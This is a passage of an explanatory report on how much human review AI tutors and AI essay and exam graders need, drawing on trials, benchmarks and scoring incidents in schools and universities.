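Barton writes that Eedi wants to let the AI run independently and alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. Reviewing only flagged conversations could work for pupils who get angry or stop replying, but it would probably miss the draft about snow, which came up in an ordinary conversation. Eedi could test a flagging rule on its existing data by counting how many of the 762 larger edits were in conversations the rule would have flagged.

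Groot told The 74 that AI could serve as a "front line" tutor, with people stepping in when a pupil derails the conversation or has a persistent misconception. Liz Cohen of the education group 50CAN was more doubtful in the same article. She expects frustrated pupils to give up more readily with an AI tutor. Tutors made many of the pacing edits to keep frustrated pupils from giving up.

Eedi's second trial with Google DeepMind began with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, and a tutor still reviews every AI message, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes four groups: static materials, a human tutor, an AI tutor given only the current question and misconception, and an AI tutor also given the pupil's history. Each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes an independent maths test at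 the end, so the trial should give a much better estimate of what the tutor and the model achieve together. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but they don't appear to be public yet. A planned American trial will also have human supervision, according to Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*.

*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers the trial most likely to involve less supervision, which covers 28 UK schools and about 15,000 pupils in the 2026–27 school year. In half of the year groups, Eedi's AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. It is unclear from the registration whether anyone reads the AI's messages before pupils do. The other year groups continue with their usual lessons, so the trial can show whether the whole package raises maths scores but not how much a reviewer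 adds.

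## AI tutors that reach students without review

Human tutors in the Eedi trial read every message before a pupil saw it. Other researchers have let an AI tutor answer students directly, with results ranging from a gain of 0.32 standard deviations to a loss of 0.37. The gains are good evidence that students can learn from messages nobody has checked. But these results help little in deciding whether to have a reviewer, because none of the studies compared checked messages with unchecked ones, and the largest loss came in courses where few students ever opened the AI tutor.

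### Gains without a reviewer

*StudentBench* (2026) is the cleanest test of an AI tutor working on its own. Researchers randomly assigned students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate courses. The AI planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and chatted with the student live, using only two prompts. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. This is a stronger claim than "no significant difference" because an equivalence test checks that any difference falls within stated bounds. But GRE questions have definite answers and many published explanations, so they are among the easiest material for a language model to teach.

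The evidence on written comments is weaker. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied American students recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The 197 who passed the attention checks were 32 years old on average and spent about an hour learning how words and pictures work together in online lessons. Researchers randomly assigned 110 of them to get feedback from GPT-5, with a relevant lecture slide and optional narration, and the other 87 to get comments that educators had written for the course. No teacher was present, and nobody checked the AI's comments on written answers before students saw them.

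Both groups improved, and the difference between them wasn't significant. The paper describes this as equivalent learning but includes no equivalence test. A rough calculation from its published statistics puts the true difference between about 0.15 standard deviations in the educators' favour and 0.4 in the AI's favour. The educators' comments were also easy to match, since everyone who answered a written question saw the same comment, whatever they had written, and a teacher who read the answers might have done better.

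Students found the AI feedback clearer and more specific, and said it took less mental effort. They rated its correctness at 4.02 out of 5, against 4.00 for the educators' comments. These judgments came from people still learning the subject, and the German physics students gave a 4.0 to feedback that contained errors.

GPT-5 wrote its comments on the multiple-choice questions in advance, one for each of the 26 options. A teacher could have read all 26 in a few minutes, and students would still have got them instantly. Only the comments on written answers had to be written on the spot, which typically took about six seconds.

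The best evidence from schools comes from Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini mode meant to lead students to an answer through questions. Teachers were supposed to run two such lessons a week for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, with a teacher in the room, and Gemini's replies went straight to their screens.

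Classes with Gemini ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. That estimate adjusts for their having started slightly behind. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.22 and could be due to chance. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

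University instructors have had similar success with AI tools they designed themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59). The researchers measured it mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't ask an AI for answers.

### Small gains in Tennessee and a puzzling loss in Maryland

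Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. A teacher or specialist led these sessions in groups of roughly four to eight students. Khanmigo answered students directly, giving hints and questions instead of solutions. The other grades had their usual sessions, some of which used practice software without a chatbot.

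The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy produces similar gains without an AI tutor. However, no group in their trial used it that way. The comparison depends on earlier, non-randomised estimates of the gain from an hour of practice, so the AI may have added something.

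Khanmigo probably didn't add much, because students hardly used it. Nearly all of them messaged it at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way.

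A newer experiment in the same county, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, did include a group that used the same practice software without AI. Among more than 6,000 students, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Instructors selected the course materials it could draw on, and it replied to students without anyone checking its answers. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate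 is less certain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

Students' overreliance on the assistant probably doesn't explain the loss, because few of them used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's own figures: only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations had come from that 15%, each user would have lost on average 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, in many cases after one session.

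Bartanen thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the result on these grounds. That may go slightly too far, since access could affect students who never use the tool. For example, an instructor who promotes an official assistant might lead students to think ChatGPT is fine too. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers or dull lecturers could also explain much of the gap. Either way, the loss is poor evidence that the assistant's answers were wrong or that students relied on them too much.

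### When correct help does harm

Students over-rely on AI when they let a model do the thinking they needed to practise. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

An AI tutor can harm a student's learning even if everything it writes is true. For example, a student who has to solve ten equations might ask for help with each. The model explains every step correctly, the student copies the steps, and all ten answers are right. In the exam, the student has to choose the first step alone, without having practiced this in the homework. A teacher who had checked the ten explanations for mistakes would have approved them all. To prevent this harm, someone has to notice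 that the student is asking for help with every equation, or limit how much help the model gives.

Limiting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help students. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to use a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after some independent reading, or a textbook with unrestricted access to the tutor. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. These students were preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well, so they had a reason to use the tutor to understand the text. Students have much less reason to do that when homework only has to be finished.

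In Maryland, 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues rightly caution that these categories don't directly show over-reliance, since a student who asks what a term means may go on to do all the thinking. By the end of term, only two instructors had the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. The others had kept or returned to the default, which gives the answer straight away, so the trial is hardly a test of AI tutoring.

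### What an average gain leaves out

Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of 90% of students by 0.35 standard deviations, while wrong feedback lowers the scores of the other 10% by 0.5. The average effect is

0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.265

which is almost exactly the result in Sierra Leone. These numbers are invented, but no average can rule them out. If a reviewer caught all the wrong feedback and the unlucky 10% gained as much as everyone else, the average would rise by only 0.085, although each of those students would be 0.85 better off.

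A difference of 0.085 is also very hard to detect. A simple trial would need about 2,200 students with reviewed messages and another 2,200 without to have an 80% chance of finding it, even if it randomised students individually. Randomising whole classes, as the researchers did in Sierra Leone, usually requires even more students. This may be one reason nobody seems to have run such a trial.

The benefit in Sierra Leone was certainly uneven. According to Google & Fab AI's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average in maths gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35, but grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. (The trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, so the published margin of error for that loss may well be too narrow.)

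Google & Fab AI suspect that motivation, digital skills and reading hold weaker students back. Their appendix shows no clear link between students' initial reading scores and their gain from Gemini, so reading may matter less than they expect. Wrong or confusing messages may also be a cause, but the trial can't confirm or exclude this. The researchers had another Gemini model sort 113,344 messages and the conversations they came from by topic, the students' goals and the kind of help Gemini gave. Of Gemini's messages, 76% asked a guiding question and only 2% gave a direct solution. None of these categories covers accuracy, and a guiding question can be based on a misreading of what the student wrote. Because students shared devices in pairs, the researchers also couldn't match conversations to individual test scores.

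Roughly half of those messages came from Gemini. If 1% of them were wrong, students read more than 500 wrong messages during the trial. The measured gain already reflects any harm those messages did. A government deciding whether to put Gemini in its schools may reasonably care most about that overall gain, especially where qualified teachers are scarce, but a teacher choosing which messages to check needs to know how many were wrong and which students got them.

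### Running the lesson and reading the messages

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers supervised the AI in the sense that they set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put students into pairs and led a discussion at the end. Google & Fab AI call these contributions essential, but none of them involved reading Gemini's messages before students did. The table separates this kind of supervision from message review in the four trials that give the clearest picture of both.

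| Study | Adult with the students | What educators decided | How they might notice a wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | None | The questions and slides | No chance during the session |
| Google & Fab AI | Class teacher | Objectives and opening prompts | Seeing a screen, or hearing the error in the discussion |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Teacher or specialist with a small group | Adjustments to each student's practice level | Seeing a screen |
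| Liu and colleagues | None required | Course materials and how directly the assistant answered | A student mentioning it |

A teacher in Sierra Leone couldn't have reviewed Gemini's messages while also running the class. The 24 classes with Gemini used it for about 15 hours each on average, and each class received roughly 2,400 messages, or one every 23 seconds. A reviewer at a desk might keep up with that, since the Eedi tutors would have had only about 11 seconds per draft at full capacity. But the teacher was also walking between 18 pairs, keeping them on task and helping them phrase questions.

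The discussion at the end of the lesson gave teachers another chance to correct mistakes. If a pair repeated something false that Gemini had told them, the teacher could correct it for the whole class. This resembles correction on appeal, and it depends on the students mentioning the false claim and the teacher recognising it as false. Several teachers said that Gemini had improved their own grasp of topics such as fractions and place value, which is a benefit of the programme but also suggests that some of them would have struggled to spot a subtle mistake.

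A teacher in the room can get students to use the tool. In 69% of cases, students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for, although Google & Fab AI had feared take-up of around 5%. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports something similar from Arizona, where teachers could assign maths problems to 6,000 middle schoolers on an AI tutoring site called Goblins. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week. That half scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used the site less or not at all, though the keener students may have practised more. Barshay suggests that teachers' control over the assignments helped. In Tennessee, however, the adults got students to practise but not to talk to the tutor.

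### Benchmarks with cooperative students

A school can't run a trial on every AI tutor it considers, so it may look at benchmarks, which score a model's replies in a fixed set of tutoring conversations. Many benchmarks give higher scores for scaffolding, which here means help that leaves the student to do the next step, such as a hint or a question, rather than instructions in a prompt.

Neagu, Wong and colleagues compared benchmark conversations with real ones in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (June 2026). They collected more than 9,000 chats from four benchmarks and five chatbots that real students had used. A language model scored each turn on how much scaffolding the tutor offered and on whether the student took it up. Uptake scores run from −1, where the student ignores the tutor's question and sets the agenda, to +1, where the student follows the tutor's lead.

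| Source of the chats | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Student uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| CoMTA, selected Khan Academy chats | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| StemChat, university science and engineering | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| RECIPE4U, university English writing | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Two chatbots with no instruction to scaffold | 1.4 and 1.7 | −0.07 and −0.02 |

Students in the benchmarks are cooperative partly because many are simulated. In two of the four benchmarks, software or a model plays the student, and the tutor opens with a set question about one problem. Real students open the chat themselves, change the subject, and leave for hours before coming back. Many just want the answer. They also don't feel rude ignoring a chatbot's question, as they would with a human tutor.

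A student who keeps refusing hints changes the tutor's behaviour, because the model then has different text to continue from. Developers have also trained these models to be helpful, which usually means answering what people ask. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot gave hints and asked questions until the student explicitly demanded the answer, then provided it. A benchmark in which no student makes that demand would score the same chatbot highly for withholding solutions.

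In the real chats, more scaffolding went with slightly more uptake (a correlation of about 0.3). Neagu and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolding may nudge students to engage. But students' behavior could equally affect how much scaffolding they get, as in the StemChat example, where the student's demand ended the scaffolding.

The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks cover school pupils, while four of the five real chatbots served university students, who may be more independent with any tutor. The exception, CoMTA, has high uptake, but its makers selected those chats as examples of effective use. One benchmark contains real pupils who cooperated, but their tutors were human. Two people who checked a sample of the uptake scores agreed with 79% of them, so small differences between chatbots mean little. The gap between about 0.3 and 0.7 is too large for scoring errors to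 explain, though some of it may come from students' age.

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing the tutor isn't necessarily bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for two hours may need a direct answer, and one who redirects the conversation may know exactly what they don't understand. The Eedi tutors often cut the AI's questions short for this reason. An AI tutor without a reviewer has to make that judgement from the chat alone, and a benchmark in which the students are all patient doesn't test whether it can.

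Accuracy checks have the same limitation. If a supplier measures errors only in tidy conversations about one problem, its error rate leaves out replies to students who have switched topics twice and pasted in half of another question. Schools that want to know how a tutor performs without review should ask for an audit of real chats from students like their own, including chats in which the student stopped cooperating.

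## Tests and exams where people check some of the scores

Scores that count usually get more checking than an AI tutor's messages. When a machine scores essays or exam scripts, people often score a share of them too. In Massachusetts in 2025, that share should have included more than a hundred of the machine's faulty scores, but the state traced the fault only after a teacher thought a pupil's results looked wrong. University researchers have tried picking out doubtful marks for people to check. This improves accuracy, but in a calculus exam the most accurate version left people to do about 70% of the grading.

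### 1,400 faulty scores in Massachusetts

In mid-July 2025, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some early results from the state MCAS test didn't fit the essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) quotes the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, who reread three of them. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

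After the broadcaster NBC10 reported the error, the state's education department (DESE) attributed it to a temporary technical issue. The issue had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or about 1 in 540, across 145 districts. Cognia, the testing contractor, had the affected essays rescored, and the department said it had resolved the issue by early August. In its statement, the department didn't explain what had gone wrong.

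The system is a purpose-built scoring engine, unlike the general-purpose models that comment on drawings and algebra. People first score thousands of essays, and the engine learns to reproduce their scores. A memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) describes a trial, years before ChatGPT existed, in which an automated engine rescored close to 400,000 responses from the 2018 tests. Because the system isn't a chatbot, the 2025 error is poor evidence of how well chatbots mark essays, but it's a useful test of how a checking system handles an unexpected fault.

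According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an automated engine scores essays first in grades 3 to 8, and trained people score 10% of them again for comparison, a check called a "read-behind". In grade 10, the engine and a person each score every essay. If the engine can't score an essay, a person does.

These rules appear to have applied in 2025. A department spokesperson confirmed the 10% check to Boston.com that September. The evidence for the grade 10 rule is weaker, since it comes only from the department's page, updated on 26 September 2025. The Lowell zero came under the 10% rule in any case, because essays are worth seven points only in grades 3 to 5 and eight points in later grades.

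### What a 10% check can catch

If all 1,400 faulty scores were in grades 3 to 8 and the department chose the 10% at random, people would have read about 140 of them. The number could easily have been 120 or 160 by chance, but the probability of missing all 1,400 is practically zero. Even a fault that affected far fewer scores would probably have appeared in the sample. A random 10% check has a 52% chance of including at least one faulty score if there are 7, and a 95% chance if there are 29.

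The check protects individual pupils much less. There was a 90% chance that nobody would reread a given essay with a faulty score, and a 73% chance that nobody would reread any of the three in Lowell.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. That's true if the purpose is to correct individual scores. But 140 examples should have been plenty to discover that something was wrong, and checking 20% would have produced only 280. Discovering a problem also depends on several things besides the number of examples.

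The reader has to check the score that the pupil will get. If the fault had arisen later, for instance when software copied scores into the results file, the read-behind would have compared the reader's score with a correct one and missed the fault. The reader also has to score the essay without being swayed by the engine's score, and the two scores have to differ enough to stand out. Two people often disagree by a point on a seven-point essay, but hardly ever by six.

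Someone then has to notice the pattern, which may be obvious only when disagreements are broken down by batch. Suppose readers normally differ from the engine by at least two points on 3% of essays, or 2,250 in a sample of 75,000. If the fault adds another 140, the statewide rate rises to about 3.2%, which few people would investigate. But if all 1,400 faulty scores came from one batch of 2,000 essays, the readers would disagree with the engine on about 140 of the 200 they sampled from that batch, or 70%.

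Finally, someone has to rescore the essays that nobody sampled. Readers in Massachusetts may well have caught the faulty scores in their sample and corrected them one at a time without anyone asking why there were so many. The department's statement attributes the discovery to the period when districts report problems with their preliminary results, and doesn't credit the read-behind.

Timing also limits reporting by districts. Massachusetts DESE's schedule allowed districts to report discrepancies from 6 to 11 August and ruled out reviewing later reports. Cognia's (2025) slides for schools told them to look for problems in the early results but to wait until that window to report certain kinds, such as wrong student numbers. Lowell reported a problem before the window opened, and the state still acted. But this safeguard depends on a teacher comparing essays with scores during the summer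 holidays, and families usually get their full reports in the autumn, after the window has closed.

### Reading the doubtful essays instead

New Jersey planned to have people score more of its essays and to use rules to choose which ones. Cambium Assessment, the contractor for the state's new tests in spring 2026, assumed in its proposal that trained people would score 25% of responses, leaving about 75% to the machine alone. The year before, the machine had been the only scorer for about 90% of essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. The actual share scored by people under the new plan may have been different from the 25% in the proposal.

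This engine is also purpose-built. It was trained on human scores from practice tests in October and November, and the state says it doesn't use generative AI. A spokesperson said the system flags "unusual" or "borderline" responses for human review. Around 2016, by contrast, New Jersey gave each piece of writing one human score and one machine score, and a second person settled large differences.

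Checking flagged scores can catch many more errors than checking the same number at random. Suppose a machine scores 100,000 essays and flags 25,000 for review. It is wrong on 12% of the flagged essays and 2% of the rest. People who read the flagged essays would see 3,000 of the 4,500 errors, while people who read a random 25,000 would see about 1,125.

But the state can't estimate the other 1,500 errors from the flagged essays. It also has to check a random sample of the essays that the machine did not flag. Even a sample of 750 would contain about 15 errors, enough to show that there is a problem.

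A technical fault may not trigger a flag at all, but it might help to have a person read any long essay that gets a zero. That would probably have caught the worst score in Lowell, though not the other two. A single bad score is a particular concern in New Jersey because the state's writing test consists of one extended response, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

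Texas offers some evidence that flags pick out the essays that people should check. Its engine, also purpose-built, sends responses to people when its confidence is low. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine did poorly on these responses, as expected if the flags work. The agency also checked a random sample, in which every question met its standards. The state was assessing its own system, but combining flags with a random sample is sensible.

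Schools in Texas asked the state to rescore 64,489 written answers in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Texas Tribune. People rescored all of them and raised the scores of more than 13,300, about one in five.

A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the engine made an error. People had given 42% of the scores that were raised on appeal, although they review only about a quarter of exam scores. That doesn't show that people are worse at scoring, because the engine sends them the difficult essays and schools choose which scores to contest.

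Appeals also cost money. Dallas sent 4,600 tests for rescoring in 2024, and about 44% came back with higher scores. The district paid $50 for each of the others, or roughly $129,000 in total, and officials said the fee limited how many they sent. The 44% covers only scores that looked suspicious enough to be worth risking the fee, so it is not an estimate of how often the engine is wrong.

### Flagging improbable marks in a calculus exam

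University researchers have tested similar checks on general-purpose models. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025), GPT-5 graded handwritten work by first-year students of biology, chemistry and health sciences in Switzerland. Teaching assistants had already graded the same scripts. The researchers scanned them, removed the assistants' coloured marks with image software, and gave GPT-5 each solution with a picture of the rubric, which awards points for individual steps such as finding a determinant or setting up an integral.

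Across 342 exams, a straight-line fit between GPT-5's totals and the assistants' totals accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). GPT-5 averaged 7.89 points and the assistants averaged 7.35, but a few exams received very different totals. Kortemeyer and colleagues consider this level of agreement good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for an exam.

They then tried to pick out the decisions that a person should check. Their method uses item response theory, a branch of test statistics that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of scores. Here every step in the rubric counts as a question. The probability that a student gets a step right is

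p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the step, and a measures how sharply the step separates strong students from weak ones. The risk of a decision is the distance between GPT-5's score for the step, from 0 to 1, and p. If the risk is above a chosen limit, a person grades the step.

The table shows what happens to a strong student (θ = 1.5), an average one (θ = 0) and a weak one (θ = −1) on an invented step with b = 0 and a = 1.2, using a limit of 0.3.

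| Student | Chance of success | If GPT-5 gives the point | If GPT-5 gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.86 | Risk 0.14, accepted | Risk 0.86, goes to a person |
| Average | 0.50 | Risk 0.50, goes to a person | Risk 0.50, goes to a person |
| Weak | 0.23 | Risk 0.77, goes to a person | Risk 0.23, accepted |

A person checks the average student's work whatever score GPT-5 gives it, because the statistics can't predict the result. So the filter saves work mainly on steps that are very easy or very hard for the student. It doesn't take the handwriting or the mathematics into account.

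The researchers compared different limits and tried a second rule that sends a step to a person whenever GPT-5 gives it almost no credit.

| Filter | Steps left for people | R² with the assistants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.85 |
| Risk limit of 0.3 | 19% | 0.89 |
| Risk limit of 0.2, plus every step with almost no credit | About 70% | 0.95 |

Checking a fifth of the steps brings a modest improvement, but reaching 0.95 takes 70% of the work the assistants were already doing. The 30% saving is probably an overestimate, because several steps belong to the same solution and a grader who has to check two of them will end up reading most of the page.

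The 0.95 is also a little hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify whether it covers only the decisions left to GPT-5. If it also includes the steps that people graded, some of the improvement is automatic, since the study treats the assistants' grades as correct and those steps therefore count as perfect agreement.

Still, the strict setting has an advantage that R² doesn't measure. A person reviews almost every decision to withhold a point, so hardly any student can lose a point based on GPT-5's scoring alone. This review prevents most wrongly withheld points. The remaining errors are mainly undeserved points for students who were expected to do well.

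### Mistakes that look plausible

With the looser setting, the filter misses errors that fit a student's record. If GPT-5 gives a weak student zero for a correct step, or a strong student a point for a wrong one, the score matches past performance and stands. The undetected errors therefore tend to widen the gap between strong and weak students, and a school that checked only the flagged decisions would not see this effect.

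The expectations also come from GPT-5's own scores, because in real use there would be no assistants' grades to learn from. If GPT-5 wrongly gives everyone zero on a step, the step looks difficult and the zeros look normal.

Something like this could easily happen with follow-up points, which assistants award when a student makes an early mistake but works correctly from the wrong result. GPT-5 was generally unable to award them. In the paper's example, a strong student made a sign error in a determinant but got the next step right given that error. The assistant gave 2 points and GPT-5 gave 1. The filter flagged GPT-5's score because it was surprising for this student to lose so many points. The same grading mistake on a weaker student's script might well have passed the filter.

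Work on the wrong page causes similar trouble. Some students wrote outside the designated pages or attached loose sheets. GPT-5 never received this work, so it treated it as missing. The zeros stand out when one problem is missing from a strong script, but when most of a script is missing, the student's estimated ability also falls, and the zeros look plausible. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest printing the questions on the answer sheet with a labelled space for each part, which is an easy fix.

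This exam was a hard case for the method because most of its points came from multiple-choice questions and many students skipped some or all of the written problems. The estimates of ability and difficulty were uncertain because there were only 18 steps to analyse. In their earlier studies of physics and chemistry exams, the researchers left a larger share of the grading to AI.

Flags based on the image itself might catch some of what the statistics miss. The May 2026 study by Levine and colleagues shows why this matters in exams. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 95% agreement with instructors, but agreement ranged from 96% to 99% on three extra-credit questions that students answered in groups during lectures and was only 89% and 93% on two questions from supervised midterms. Exam conditions may not explain the gap, since the questions and courses also differed, but the fixed cameras that students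 used in the exams produced some blurred pictures.

If grading is 89% accurate per rubric item and errors are independent, 44% of answers to a question with five items would have at least one wrong decision. The real share is probably lower because a blurred photo can cause errors on several items at once.

Levine and colleagues expected some models to be consistently stricter than others, so that disagreement between models could have served as a flag for human review. They found no consistent pattern. But the models invented text most often when photos were blurred or rotated, so photo quality may be a more useful flag.

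### Essays at three UK universities

Essays are harder to check than algebra because good markers disagree about them. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a Cambridge-led research project, compared AI marks with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The essays included coursework and exam answers from 2022 to 2025. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have newer versions.

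The researchers combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares these combined marks with the human marks, which run from 0 to 100. Degree bands are the British classes, from a First down to a Fail, and most are ten marks wide. The last column shows how similarly people and AI ranked the essays. A value of 1 means they ranked them in the same order.

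| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.36 |

The Cambridge announcement *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (ai@cam, 2026) says that AI gave essays the same band as human markers around half the time. That figure is an average of the rates at the three universities. Across all the essays, agreement was about 44%, because most of them came from Manchester Metropolitan, where agreement was lower.

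Band agreement makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If two markers differ by five marks and the bands are ten marks wide, they will disagree about the band roughly half the time. OpRaise notes that human markers often agree only moderately too, and that the models at Cambridge came close to the level of agreement expected between people. But the study didn't have a second person mark the same essays independently, so it can't show how much better a colleague would have done. Regardless, the rank correlation of 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan is too low to defend.

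### Too few high and low marks

The models' marks bunched in the middle. An essay with a human mark of 75 typically got several marks less from AI, and one with a human mark of 50 got several more. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the essays one person marks highest include some that were marked generously by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the AI marks were less spread out overall, with a spread that ranged from 82% of the human spread for Claude at Nottingham down to 47% for Gemini at Cambridge.

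If human marks follow a bell curve with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, about 16% of essays would get a First, which requires 70. If the standard deviation shrank to 82% of its original size, with the same average, about 11% would. At 47%, fewer than 2% would.

A university could use simple arithmetic to stretch the marks back to their normal spread. This would produce the right number of Firsts, but not necessarily for the right students, because stretching the marks doesn't change how the essays rank.

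The bunching also remained with the prompts that worked best. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, with different combinations of marking criteria, scoring steps and information about the usual spread of marks. Some of the prompts told the model to avoid the bias.

The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These features had almost no relation to the human marks. The effects were mostly small, but they are construct-irrelevant variance, which students could exploit by padding their essays.

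The direction of the errors varies. In a 2026 study by Smith, Shore and Francis and their co-authors, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays against seven criteria. AI tended to give higher marks than people did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). A correction that works for one course could therefore make marks worse in another, and OpRaise recommends that each university test a system on its own essays first.

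### When three models agree

Running several models and having people read only the essays on which they disagree is risky, because the models can agree on a mark that a person would not give. In the OpRaise results, the models agreed with one another more closely than with people. They were also very consistent when they marked 100 essays repeatedly over five days, with Gemini and Claude giving identical marks at least 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 doing so 84% of the time.

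All three models agreed on the band for 56% of essays, so a person would have to read the other 44%. But the combined mark was in a different band from the human one for about 56% of essays. Even if that included every essay the models disagreed on, it leaves about 12% of all essays for which all three models chose the same band and the human markers chose another. The true figure is almost certainly higher. Some of those human marks may be the mistaken ones, but nobody would find out, because nobody would review the essays on which the models agreed.

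OpRaise suggests using AI to check human marking. A person and a model mark every essay separately, and if their marks differ widely, the essay goes to another person. This adds marking time, but it could catch a tired marker's mistake, and the model can't settle a mark by itself. The comparison is only useful if the first marker decides on a mark before seeing the model's.

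## How well people check AI grades and feedback

Human oversight only helps if the reviewer notices the errors. The invented teacher who checked 120 homework comments caught four out of five errors, but hardly anyone has measured how many real teachers catch. In one large experiment, teachers corrected unfairly harsh scores less fully when they believed the scores came from AI. In everyday use, teachers pass on most AI comments unchanged, which could mean that the comments are good or that teachers aren't checking them closely.

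### Twelve experts and 82 answers

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) watched people check AI grades in four workshops. Each workshop had three experts, who were computer science students in two of the workshops and psychology researchers in the other two. All 12 had marked student work before, but they had little or no experience of using AI for it. OpenAI's o4-mini had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grades against a sample solution. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grades.

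That is less than 15 seconds for each of the 82 answers. Most participants still began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and many found it frustrating, boring or stressful. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist said. A computer scientist felt that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and said "we can't say it is the AI".

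Some of the frustration probably came from the set-up, since nobody can read 82 exam answers carefully in 20 minutes. The paper does describe the task as free of direct time pressure, and participants were mainly supposed to try out approaches. Still, regrading might have felt slow but not hopeless if they had had a whole afternoon.

Afterwards the participants preferred to check only some of the answers. One idea was to look for undeserved points, starting with answers that had received full marks or zero and with unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst. Another was to look for students who had failed because the AI was too strict. Some wanted to start with the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

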